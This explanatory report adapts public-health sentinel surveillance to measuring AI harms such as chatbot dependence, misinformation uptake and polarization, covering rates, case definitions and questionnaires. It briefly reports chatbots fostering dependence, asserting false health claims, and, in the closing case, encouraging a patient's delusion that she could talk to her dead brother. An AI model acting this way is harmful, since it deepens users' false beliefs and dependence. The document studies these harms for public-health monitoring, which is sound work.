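# Designing sentinel surveillance networks to detect societal harms from deployed AI

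## Sentinel surveillance and the AI harms it might track

Sentinel surveillance is a public health method for tracking a disease in a whole population by collecting good data every week from a few chosen places. It is best known for its use with influenza, which the World Health Organization (WHO) has tracked since 1952 through a network that now has 160 laboratories in 130 countries, according to WHO's *Expanding the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (2025). The same method might suit some harms that AI systems cause when used by very large numbers of people, particularly dependence on chatbots, belief in false claims and political polarization. No organisation appears to run a sentinel network for these harms as of December 2026, though companies, governments and volunteers already collect some of the data that such a network would need.

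### Kinds of surveillance

WHO's *Surveillance in emergencies* defines public health surveillance as the continuous and systematic collection, analysis and interpretation of health data. Surveillance is meant to lead to action, and the surveillance chapter of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Jamison et al., 2006) quotes a 1976 rule that collection and analysis should not use up resources if no action follows. A single study of how attached teenagers feel to chatbots is therefore research, but it becomes surveillance if researchers ask the same questions in the same schools every month and somebody is ready to respond to the answers.

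Epidemiologists classify surveillance systems in several overlapping ways, including whether they are passive or active. In passive surveillance, officials wait for reports, such as the dengue cases that US law requires doctors to report. In active surveillance, officials look for cases themselves, as health workers do for polio when they search clinics and communities for people with sudden limp paralysis. Murray and Cohen (2016) write in *Infectious Disease Surveillance* that active surveillance finds more cases but needs so much staff and money that many agencies rely on passive surveillance instead.

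Systems also differ in what they count. Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis. About 83% of US emergency departments send visit data to a national syndromic system, often within 24 hours. Network for Public Health Law's *Syndromic Surveillance* (2025) mentions that Idaho used such data to learn which patients arrive with suicidal thoughts. Symptom data arrive sooner than diagnoses but are less specific. A "rash illness" may be mild rubella or a deadly hemorrhagic fever, and a fall in one disease can hide a rise in another with the same symptoms.

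Event-based surveillance starts from news, rumours and tips rather than standard counts. *Event-based Surveillance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the example of a teacher who notices that unusually many children are absent with similar symptoms and tells a local health official. Someone then has to check whether the event is real.

In sentinel surveillance, the organisers pick a limited number of sites and ask each for complete, careful reports. WHO, for instance, coordinates more than 100 hospitals in over 54 countries where dedicated staff look for every case of meningitis, pneumonia and sepsis. According to Oregon State University's *Surveillance*, this approach makes sense when good data are needed, passive reporting cannot supply them, and an active search of the whole population would be too expensive. *Disease Control Priorities* rates sentinel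 systems as excellent for detecting large problems but possibly insensitive to rare events, since a new disease may first appear somewhere without a site.

### From a patient to a weekly figure

Suppose a woman with a fever and a cough visits a family doctor in Oregon. The practice belongs to ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient providers across the United States that report to CDC. Her symptoms fit the network's definition of influenza-like illness, so the practice adds her to the week's tally for her age group and doesn't have to test her for influenza.

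At the end of the week, someone at the practice enters the tally of patients with flu-like illness on a website. According to CDC's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet*, the practice also reports the total number of patients seen for any reason. CDC calculates the percentage of visits for flu-like illness in each state, then weights the states by population to get a national percentage. It compares that figure with the previous week's and with a baseline, which is the normal level outside the flu season plus a margin. The baseline for the 2025–26 season is 3.1%. CDC publishes the result in a weekly public report called FluView. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* states that providers reported more than 124 million patient visits in the 2024–25 season.

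The work at each site is light, and the second number, total visits, makes the first one usable. A practice with 40 flu-like patients in a week could be in the middle of an outbreak, or it could just be large. But because the second number counts visits, not people, the share of visits for flu-like illness can rise even when flu doesn't. If 40 of a practice's 1,000 visits are for flu-like illness, the share is 4%. If half of the other patients then stay away, it rises to 7.7%. ILINet also counts any other infection that causes a fever and a cough. CDC therefore reads ILINet data alongside eight other sources, including laboratory tests and hospital admissions.

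"Sentinel" is also the name of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for monitoring the safety of medical products already on the market. The FDA launched the Sentinel System in 2016, after a 2007 law required it to build one. The system is a distributed database of health records. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that insurers and health care organisations keep their own records in a common format, run the FDA's analysis programs on them locally, and send back results without patients' identities. The system uses records that billing and treatment already produce, rather than reports from hand-picked clinics like ILINet's.

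### Numerators and denominators

A rate is the number of cases (the numerator) divided by the number of people, visits or uses among which they arose (the denominator). To tell whether a small town with a thousand flu cases is worse off than New York City with a hundred thousand, we need a denominator for each place, such as its population.

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. Incidence counts only new cases over a stated time among people who did not have the condition at the start. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* gives an example of each. If 400 of 5,000 dormitory residents had flu at some point in a winter term, the prevalence for that term was 8%. If one student in a class of 25 arrives ill on Monday and two more fall ill on Wednesday, the incidence is 2 out of 24, or 8.3 per 100 per week. The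 denominator is 24 because the student who was already ill cannot become a new case.

When people enter and leave the group being observed, as users of an app do, epidemiologists add up the time each person spent at risk. Three new cases over a combined 87 months of observation give a rate of 3.45 per 100 person-months.

Prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by how long the condition lasts. From the late 1990s, the prevalence of HIV in the textbook's data rose while incidence held steady, because new treatments kept patients alive. Dependence on chatbots could behave the same way. At a hypothetical rate of 2 new cases per 100 users a year, about 1% of users would be dependent at any time if cases lasted six months, and about 6% if they lasted three years. Analysts who tracked only prevalence could mistake slow recovery for a rise in new cases.

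Murray and Cohen note that most sentinel sites have no defined population, so they can count cases but not calculate rates. These counts can still show a trend if the people who come to the sites, and their reasons for coming, stay much the same. That is a strong assumption for AI, because its use changes so fast.

### Three harms that incident reports miss

An incident report works well for a single event such as a car crash, because it describes who used which system and what went wrong. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote earlier researchers who asked what happens when a harm is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". Dependence, misinformation uptake and polarization are all somewhat like this,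 though for different reasons.

Dependence roughly means relying on a chatbot for company, comfort or decisions so heavily that the rest of the user's life suffers and cutting back is hard. Children may be at special risk, and Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) calls companion bots (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) a public health problem, citing addictive design and the disruption of social skills. The cases that become known are mostly the terrible ones. Researchers at Stanford mention several reported suicides after long conversations with chatbots, along with OpenAI's estimate that more than a million of its users show suicidal intent in a given week. That estimate doesn't measure harm done by chatbots, since people in crisis will talk to whatever is available and some of them may get help from it. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental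 Health* points out that it is hard to establish whether distress sends people to chatbots or chatbots add to the distress. Neither figure includes people who have gradually stopped seeing friends, because there was no event to report.

Misinformation uptake occurs when someone comes to believe a false claim because of an AI system, whether a chatbot asserted it or someone used AI to produce the article or video that carried it. The harm is the belief itself, not mere exposure to the claim. The believer may suffer directly, for example by refusing a treatment that works, and other people suffer when many believers vote or skip vaccinations because of the claim. Incident reports miss this harm because people who hold a false belief think it is true and so see nothing to report.

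Polarization is a growing distance or hostility between political groups. It damages a society's ability to settle disputes and govern itself, and no individual is a "case" of it in the way that a patient is a case of flu. A million conversations might each move one person's opinion very slightly. Each conversation would look harmless in a log, and any effect would be visible only in the spread of opinion across the population.

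The number of users makes this worse. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the trade site PPC Land. A harm that affects one in a thousand of 1.2 billion users affects 1.2 million people. A log with ten thousand entries could not show whether the true rate was one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Sentinel sites are good at detecting harms on this scale, but suicides linked to chatbots are rare enough at any one site that event-based reporting will probably catch them sooner.

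### Who monitors deployed AI now

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the available information into three kinds by where in the supply chain it arises.

Integration and usage information covers how many people and businesses use a model, and in which industries and regions. Model hosts, the companies whose servers run the models, hold most of it, though a government can collect some by survey, as the US Census Bureau does when it asks firms about their AI use. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, such as how many requests to a chatbot amount to therapy. The application's operator has this information in its logs. Impact and incident information covers what happens to people afterwards, and it comes from incident reports, surveys of affected groups, and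 indicators such as employment rates.

Companies hold most of the data on how many people use AI and how much (the denominators, in epidemiological terms), while the public has only scattered counts of harm (the numerators). Stein and colleagues want governments to combine the two, so that researchers can compare changes in people's lives with changes in AI use. This is harder when several firms share a product. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it has the whole record. With Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, the app's maker receives the usage data, and the model's host also processes them but owes its customer confidentiality. If somebody downloads an open-weight model (one whose files are free to copy) and runs it on a home computer, no company has a record of that use.

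The main public sources on incidents are databases built from news coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them. A typical entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026), contains an AI-generated summary of "multiple reports" that American children and teenagers came to harm through chatbots. It combines explicit content, psychological distress and suicides in a single record. Such an entry is useful as an alert and is event-based surveillance in the strict sense. But it covers an unknown number of young people out of an unknown number of users, so counting entries will not give a rate. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", so the count could change with what editors find interesting.

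NIST held three of these workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six categories of monitoring, from whether a system still works as intended to its "large-scale impacts". The findings record what practitioners say they lack, and nobody measured how much monitoring takes place. Participants described basic gaps in monitoring large-scale impacts. They said that organisations have no settled metrics for human well-being, incident logs do not capture diffuse harm, and the effects of open-weight models are hard to trace after release. Other gaps they named would hurt a sentinel network just as much. Developers often do not know whether a user is a child, a doctor or an elderly person in care, and tracking anything over a long period takes extra logging and patience.

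Better access to company records would fill only part of this gap. Rao and colleagues cite Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study aggregate patterns in its users' conversations, and repeat its developers' caution that chat data do not directly reveal the full effects on society. Chat logs do not record what happens after the user closes the app. The NIST report, the most recent US government review of how to monitor deployed AI, covers only AI systems and the components around them to keep its task manageable. It therefore excludes societal indicators, such as surveys of how lonely, misinformed or divided people are.

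## Deciding what the network must find out

The organisers of a sentinel network have to decide what it is for before they choose sites. WHO's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013) advised health planners to settle their priorities first, because these largely determine a system's design and size. A country that only wants to know when its flu season begins can sample whichever patients are convenient. If it also wants to know who is likely to become severely ill, clinics have to record much more about each patient and select patients more carefully. Estimating how many people fall ill across the population is harder still, because any bias in the choice of sites or patients carries over into the estimate.

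WHO also matched each objective to the decisions it could inform. For example, knowing when and where flu is spreading lets officials alert hospitals and time vaccinations, and knowing how much severe illness flu causes helps them divide money between diseases. Questions about AI can be matched to decisions in the same way, and those that no decision depends on are better left to researchers.

### Four purposes

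A network for AI harms could have at least four purposes: detecting new harms, tracking trends in known ones, estimating the total burden of harm, and evaluating interventions. These purposes are easy to confuse because they all involve people who have been harmed, but data that serve one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

To notice a new kind of harm, organisers need to search widely and quickly, and they can tolerate many false leads. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms. Some came from people grieving for an AI companion that a company had discontinued, the sort of harm a fixed questionnaire easily misses.

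These posts are a poor guide to how common any harm is. Reddit's users are younger and more often male, American and highly educated than the public. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 15 of the 50 posts that the model had flagged did not describe an AI harm. The data may also exaggerate how fast some harms grew, because Rowe and colleagues picked their 1,000 forums by how often people wrote about AI harms there in May and June 2026, and then looked back over 18 months. That leaves out forums where such posts had already died down.

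To follow a trend, organisers repeat the same measurement at the same sites. The measurement can have a large error as long as the error stays the same. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 60% of dependent users and never counts anyone by mistake. If the true number among the people surveyed rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the count rises from 600 to 900, which correctly shows a 50% increase. But both counts are 40% too low. To estimate total burden, meaning all the harm in the population, the organisers would have to work out how many cases the questionnaire misses and whether the people at their sites resemble everyone else.

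Trend data are more useful if collection starts early. When the 2009 flu pandemic arrived, most countries had no established surveillance of severe respiratory illness, so they struggled to compare the pandemic with earlier flu seasons. A government that starts measuring chatbot dependence only after a scandal will likewise struggle to compare its results with earlier levels.

Judging an intervention requires a comparison. For flu vaccines, researchers can take patients who visit sentinel clinics with the same symptoms and compare the vaccination rate among those who test positive for flu with the rate among those who test negative. They can do this because the clinics record vaccination and run a laboratory test. If a law required chatbots to remind users to take breaks, a network could help judge the law only if its sites recorded which users got the reminders, or had measured dependence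 for some time before the law took effect.

### The mosaic principle

WHO's 2013 standards recommended sentinel sites for common conditions. WHO argued that, for these conditions, collecting data from every clinic costs far more and generally gives officials no more information than a well-designed set of sites. But WHO stated that the standards did not describe a system for rapidly detecting new flu strains. To contain a new strain, officials have to find it while it has infected few people in one place, and that place may well have no sentinel site. To detect new strains, WHO wanted doctors and others to report unusual events to the health authorities immediately.

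WHO's *Implementing the integrated sentinel surveillance of influenza and other respiratory viruses* replaced those standards in 2024 and extended them to COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in babies. The sites' main purpose is still to monitor illnesses and the viruses that cause them. WHO says countries may have to adjust the sites to use them for additional purposes.

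The idea behind the new guidance comes from WHO's *Crafting the mosaic* (2023), which starts from the premise that no single surveillance system can meet every need. Each country instead combines several systems, like tiles in a mosaic, to suit its objectives. The core systems for detecting a new virus include laboratory networks and event-based reporting by health workers and communities. Sentinel sites are a core system for monitoring viruses that already circulate widely. To judge interventions, countries mostly need dedicated studies, although sentinel sites can supply some of the data.

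ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, takes much the same view. In its *Integrated respiratory virus surveillance guidance for the EU/EEA* (2026), ECDC values event-based surveillance for its speed and sensitivity, and keeps clinics and hospitals as the main source for routine monitoring. It treats measuring disease burden and the effects of interventions as a separate objective that needs further studies and often outside data, such as vaccination records.

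The division isn't absolute. WHO mentions that sentinel clinics in Laos helped identify people infected with a new flu virus. The organisers of an AI network might get lucky in the same way, but they shouldn't count on it.

### Rare harms and common ones

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 4 million of whom use a chatbot at least once a week, and that 1% of these users, or 40,000 people, are harmfully dependent on it. The 1% is not an estimate of the real rate. The country's planners don't know how many users are dependent, and they have a budget of $2 million a year, or 50 cents per weekly user, to find out.

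Suppose that chatbots also contribute to something much rarer, such as a psychotic episode that puts the user in hospital, at a rate of 1 case per 100,000 users a year. The whole country would then have 40 cases a year. If the network's sites cover 50,000 users, the expected number of cases at the sites is:

50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5

Each user has a 0.99999 chance of getting through the year unharmed. If cases are independent, the chance that all 50,000 users do so is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%. The sites therefore have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one case in a year, even if they recognise every case that comes in.

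If the rate doubled, the chance of seeing a case would rise to 63%. Planners who saw one case this year and none last year would learn almost nothing about whether the problem was growing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at the original rate, the sites would need to cover about 300,000 users.

Open case reporting, in which any doctor, relative or journalist can send in a case, does much better here because it draws on all 4 million users. Even if people report only one case in ten, officials can expect four reports a year and have a 98% chance of receiving at least one. But they won't know the true rate, because they can't tell whether people reported one case in ten or one in three. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes the same weakness in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, which has too few minor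 events and too many famous ones.

Dependence, by contrast, is easier to find with a survey than through incident reports. If 1% of users were dependent, the same 50,000 users would include 500 dependent ones, and a survey of 2,000 would include about 20, though detecting a change would take a larger sample. Incident reports would miss nearly all of them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that surveys and company data have to replace incident reports when a harm is this common or this private.

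So sentinel sites suit dependence and widely held false beliefs. Repeated surveys at the sites could also track political hostility, though with more difficulty. Suicides, psychotic episodes and poisonings after bad medical advice need open case reporting, as does any harm that nobody has thought of yet. A false claim that began to spread last week also needs it, because the questionnaire won't cover that claim.

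Harms that are rare overall but common in a small group are an exception. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names teenagers who form attachments to chatbots, and people in crisis who use unregulated therapy bots, as groups that may suffer disproportionately. If the rate among patients at certain psychiatric clinics were 1 in 1,000 a year, sites covering 5,000 of those patients could expect five cases a year and would almost certainly see at least one. The planners could learn a lot about those patients, but they couldn't apply the rate to other chatbot users.

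### Turning a purpose into a question

"Is chatbot dependence getting worse?" is too vague for anyone to design a network around. It could refer to all adults or only to users, and to new cases or existing ones. Mengesha and colleagues propose a form called SORT, which they adapted from a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. It has four parts:

- The **subject** is who or what is at risk.
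- The **opportunity** is what exposes the subject to the harm.
- The **risk event** is the harm to be counted.
- The **timeframe** is the period of observation.

The question is then how many risk events occur per timeframe among subjects that have the opportunity. The subject and opportunity together define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator. The subject doesn't have to be a person. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in their own case study on self-harm.

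A question can also be too narrow. If it covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an analyst may find few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or surviving teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high share of partial matches as a hint to revise the question.

For dependence, the planners of the invented country could ask:

*Among adults who use a chatbot at least once a week, how many are harmfully dependent on it in each quarter?*

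The health ministry would act on the answer by funding treatment or advising doctors, and a consumer regulator could press companies to change their products. The question measures prevalence, so a rise could come from slower recovery as well as from new cases. Monitoring teenagers would require a separate question and probably different sites.

Misinformation uptake needs a different design:

*Among adults who asked a chatbot about their health during the month, how many began to believe at least one false claim on a set list in that month?*

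The word "began" makes the count more expensive, because interviewers have to question the same people at least twice. The count would also include people who picked up a claim from a friend or a newspaper, so it gives an upper limit on how many of these adults picked up a listed claim because of chatbots. A public health agency could use it to decide which claims to correct and to show chatbot companies where their answers seem to go wrong.

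Polarization fits the form badly. One attempt would be:

*Among adults who come across political material made by AI, directly or through other people, how many feel strong hostility towards supporters of a rival party in each half-year?*

The opportunity is the first problem, because someone who never opens a chatbot may still read posts written by one, or argue with a neighbour who uses one. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this ambient exposure and recommends that researchers account for it, particularly when comparing periods before and after AI came into wide use. If nearly every adult is exposed, the planners have few unexposed people to compare them with. The risk event is also a problem, because the planners have to draw a line between mild and strong hostility, and opinion could shift considerably without many people crossing it.

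It is also less clear who should act. An electoral commission could tighten the rules on political advertising made with AI. But a government that monitors hostility towards its own supporters has a conflict of interest, so the planners might reasonably publish the figures and leave the response to others.

None of these questions will uncover a harm the planners didn't name, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method can't identify new ways AI causes harm. Open reports can partly make up for this. If relatives reported that people were giving up prescribed medicines on a chatbot's advice, the planners could add a question about it to the next survey to learn whether it was common.

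On 2 million dollars a year, the planners can't pursue all four purposes equally. Their best choice is probably to design the sites to track the trend in dependence and run a small open reporting service alongside them for rare and new harms. Dependence is common enough for the sites to measure, and a ministry is ready to respond to it. The planners can use occasional studies at the same sites to estimate total burden and test interventions, much as WHO suggests for complex questions about flu.

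## Writing case definitions for dependence and misinformation uptake

To count the weekly users who are "harmfully dependent" on a chatbot, planners need a case definition that settles in advance who qualifies, because two interviewers could easily disagree. WHO's definition of influenza-like illness is a useful model because it is short. It requires an acute respiratory infection that began within the last 10 days, with a measured fever of at least 38°C and a cough. A nurse can apply it in a minute without a laboratory.

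This wording comes from the 2013 standards that WHO replaced in December 2024. The *Global Influenza Programme* page on WHO's website lists the new guidance but still has the old wording. *Patterns of influenza in Iraq*, which covers sentinel data from 2021 to 2025, also uses the old wording.

### Why a loose definition works for flu

The definition is a poor test for influenza. In *Evaluation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Case Definitions* (2025), Vega Ocasio, Patel and colleagues followed health workers at two hospitals in Lima and tested nasal swabs from 1,450 illnesses, some as mild as a runny nose. Only 21% to 35% of the influenza infections met the definitions of flu-like illness from WHO, CDC and the British health agency. Of the illnesses that met a definition, 13% were influenza. The definition does better among people ill enough to see a doctor,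 for whom WHO's *End-to-end integration of SARS-CoV-2 and influenza sentinel surveillance* (2022) gives a sensitivity of 45% to 55% and a specificity of 85% to 95%.

WHO accepts these errors because the definition is meant to show trends, and because laboratories test a sample of the patients. Suppose clinics report 1,000 patients with flu-like illness in a week, and a laboratory tests 150 of them and finds influenza in 30. Then about 200 of the 1,000 probably had it. The estimate still leaves out people who had influenza without a fever.

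Small changes in a definition's wording can change which cases are counted. Until 2011, WHO's definition of influenza-like illness required a sudden fever above 38°C, a cough or sore throat, and no other diagnosis. Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues (2017), in *Revision of clinical case definitions*, explain that the last condition excluded people with asthma or heart failure, who are more likely to become severely ill. WHO also changed "above 38°C" to "38°C or more" because some doctors rounded slightly higher temperatures down to 38. The old definition's specificity ranged from 0% when little influenza was circulating to 60–90% in the main season, so a definition tested in one setting may perform very differently in another.

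The right case definition also depends on what the network is meant to detect. WHO drops the fever requirement for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) because often more than half of infected young children and elderly patients have no fever. Clinics that track both influenza and RSV record whether each patient has a fever, and the laboratory uses that record to decide which tests to run. A network for AI harms could likewise store people's answers to each question, so that analysts can apply a revised definition to old data.

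### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Disease investigators often sort cases by how certain the diagnosis is. A suspected case has the symptoms. A probable case has further evidence, such as recent contact with a confirmed patient, and a confirmed case usually has a positive laboratory test. WHO's 1999 surveillance standards made a simpler split for influenza, with a clinical definition for doctors and separate laboratory criteria, such as a fourfold rise in antibodies. Sorting cases this way lets officials publish a quick count of suspected cases and a smaller, more reliable count later.

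Chatbot dependence has no laboratory test. The nearest substitute is a structured interview with a clinician, which is too expensive to give everyone. A questionnaire alone works badly when few people have the condition.

Suppose the planners' questionnaire has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of users are dependent. Out of 10,000 users, 100 are dependent, and 90 of them screen positive. So do 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. In total, 585 people (5.85%) screen positive, but only about 15% of them are dependent.

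Suppose true prevalence doubles to 2%. The questionnaire catches 180 of 200 dependent users and wrongly counts 490 of the other 9,800, so measured prevalence rises by only about a seventh, to 6.70%.

A small drift in specificity could hide this change or be mistaken for it. If specificity fell from 95% to 94% while true prevalence stayed at 1%, the measured figure would rise to 6.84%, higher than if dependence had doubled. Specificity could fall this way if employers made chatbots part of more jobs. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study, includes the item "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". An office worker might agree for reasons unrelated to emotional dependence.

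Epidemiologists can correct a measured prevalence if they know how accurate the test is:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false positives, and the denominator allows for the cases the test missed. In the example, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, which gives the correct answer of 1%.

But the planners would have to know the specificity almost exactly. The formula would give 2.2% if they believed it was 96%, and an impossible −0.2% if they believed it was 94%. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less, since using 80% instead of 90% changes the answer only to 1.1%. Specificity matters more because 99% of the users are not dependent, so each percentage point of error adds or removes about as many people as there are real cases. For a condition that affected 20% of users, the same one-point mistakes in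 specificity would give answers between 19% and 21%.

To estimate specificity to within one percentage point either way, clinicians would have to interview about 1,800 people who are not dependent, and repeat the exercise as habits changed. Interviewing only the people who screen positive takes far fewer interviews. A survey of 2,000 users would require about 117, which should confirm about 18 cases. Dividing 18 by the 90% sensitivity gives 20 cases, or 1% of the sample. The interviews confirm cases as laboratory tests do for flu, although clinicians make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 99 false positives, they would add about five cases to the 18.

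### The published scales

Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven questionnaires that planners could choose from. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found no shared definition of what the questionnaires should measure. Some researchers treated dependence and addiction as the same thing, while others insisted that they differ. Many adapted scales for other addictions, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built their scale from interviews and theories of problematic internet use.

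| Scale | Items | What the items cover | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, harm to daily life | 1,040 adults in Taiwan |
| Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale | 5 | Feeling vulnerable, keeping up with others, fear of becoming obsolete | 528 university students |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood, negative effects | Chinese college students |
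| AI Dependence Scale | 5 | Symptoms of smartphone addiction, reworded for AI | 3,843 Chinese adolescents |

These scales would pick out different people. Someone who hardly uses AI but fears losing a job to it could score fairly high on the second. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) describes another scale, the LLM-D12, which separates practical reliance from emotional attachment. Its designers left out loss of control because they did not intend the scale to diagnose addiction.

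A prevalence figure also needs a cut-off, the score at which a person counts as a case. According to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* calls the top quarter of scores "high". By that rule, a quarter of the original sample scores high even if nobody in it has a problem.

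*Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* uses a cut-off of 40 for 241 students whose average score was 38. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 43% of the students would count as at risk. The researchers defended the cut-off with a program that sorted the scores into two clusters, whose centres had a midpoint of 42, but a program set to find two clusters will find them in almost any set of scores. *Hypersexual Behavior Inventory for Men Who Have Sex with Men*, a study of an unrelated questionnaire, warns that checking a cut-off against groups drawn from the same answers probably exaggerates its accuracy.

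Researchers have mostly validated the chatbot scales with factor analysis, a statistical check on whether answers to related items rise and fall together. A scale can pass this check even if its high scorers are well. *Clinical utility and psychometric validity of the International Adjustment Disorder Questionnaire* describes a better test, in which clinicians in South Africa interviewed working adults and found 84 with adjustment disorder, an unusually severe reaction to a stressful event. The questionnaire missed one of them and wrongly flagged three people without it. Vasiliu finds that the evidence on problematic chatbot use still lacks clinical correlates, so the planners have no good source for the 90% and 95% in their example.

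### Is heavy use a disorder?

The scales have produced some alarming figures. Vasiliu cites a survey in Zimbabwe in which 33% of 248 undergraduates showed addictive patterns of use, and a study of Chinese adolescents in which AI dependence rose from 17% to 24% within a semester. The Chinese study used the five reworded smartphone items, and its sample fell from 5,057 participants in the first round to 3,843 in the second, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed in the study.

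Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid category. Critics see little convincing evidence that users lose control or that their lives suffer, and they suspect another moral panic about a new technology. Vasiliu adds that the scales risk circularity. If researchers write items by adding "chatbot" to the symptoms of an established addiction, anyone who agrees with them will look addicted. There is a similar debate about social media, where *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises doubts about much older questionnaires.

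The critics are probably right about the scales, but some people do seem to come to harm. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five chatbot lovers and whose sleep and work suffered. Plenty of programmers use a chatbot for longer than that every day and are fine, so hours of use are a bad criterion for dependence, whichever side is right about addiction.

The network can count people who have lost control of their use and whose lives have suffered, without deciding whether dependence is a disorder. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, but most of their definitions require negative consequences.

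### A draft definition of dependence

Vasiliu tentatively proposes four signs of problematic use: loss of control, harm to work, study or social life, reliance on the chatbot to manage moods, and continued use despite known harm. The planners could require the first two and only record the others. A definition that required emotional reliance would miss people who can't make a decision without a chatbot but never turn to it for comfort.

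For adults who use a chatbot at least once a week, the tiers might be:

- A suspected case reports, on a questionnaire about the past three months, both failed attempts to cut back and harm to work, study, sleep or relationships.
- A probable case also gives a trained interviewer a specific example of each, such as deleting the app and reinstalling it the same night, or losing a job.
- A confirmed case has a structured interview with a clinician, who finds that both problems lasted at least a month and that chatbot use plausibly contributed to the harm.

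The definition does not exclude people with depression or anxiety. Vasiliu cites evidence that these conditions tend to come before AI dependence, so excluding people who have them would repeat WHO's old mistake with asthma. Clinicians should still record the conditions because they may explain some of the harm.

The definition of dependence will miss people who are happy with their use and have never tried to cut back, such as a man who has dropped all his friends for an AI companion. Planners could count them separately, as users who report harm without loss of control. Adding them to the main count would mean deciding for them that they should want to stop.

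### Seeing, believing and acting on a false claim

Identifying misinformation uptake doesn't require a diagnosis, but people often confuse seeing a false claim with believing it. For example, a man might read in a chatbot's answer that antibiotics cure flu, come to believe it, and take leftover antibiotics the next time he has a fever. He might also read the claim and dismiss it, or take the pills only because his wife insists.

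The planners need to count only new beliefs, so a case of misinformation uptake could be a person who rejects a false claim or has no opinion on it in one interview, then calls it probably or definitely true in the next. People who also report acting on the claim would form a separate, more serious category. This group matters most to a health ministry, but it will be smaller and harder to measure.

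Careless answers can make misinformation uptake look much higher than it is. Suppose nobody changes their mind all month, but 10% of the people interviewed answer at random, with equal odds of accepting or rejecting each claim. For any one claim, a quarter of these people will reject it the first time and accept it the second. With ten false claims on the list, 94% of the random responders will appear to have adopted at least one. That is 9.4% of everyone interviewed, even though nobody's beliefs changed.

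The planners should therefore publish a figure for each claim and drop the total for "at least one". They can also add a few invented claims that nobody has circulated. If 3% of people seem to adopt an invented claim and 4% seem to adopt a circulating one, only about one percentage point is likely to be genuine uptake. Interviewers would have to tell people which claims were false, or the survey would spread misinformation. Telling them after the first interview will change their answers in the second, so interviewers should wait until a person leaves the survey.

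Somebody also has to decide which claims are false. If the health ministry does it alone, its critics may suspect that it is counting them as misinformed. A panel of independent doctors could list the false claims before each round and publish its evidence. It could leave out claims on which the evidence is divided, including many political claims.

Even a careful panel will sometimes be wrong. Early in 2020, CDC advised healthy Americans against wearing masks, then reversed itself in April, so a survey that judged answers by official advice in March could have counted the wrong people as misinformed. The panel should date each verdict so that analysts can rescore the stored answers after a reversal.

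### "AI-associated psychosis"

A label can spread before anyone has agreed on its criteria. The news media had reported a number of people who developed delusions while using chatbots before *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described one of the first cases from clinical practice. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy.

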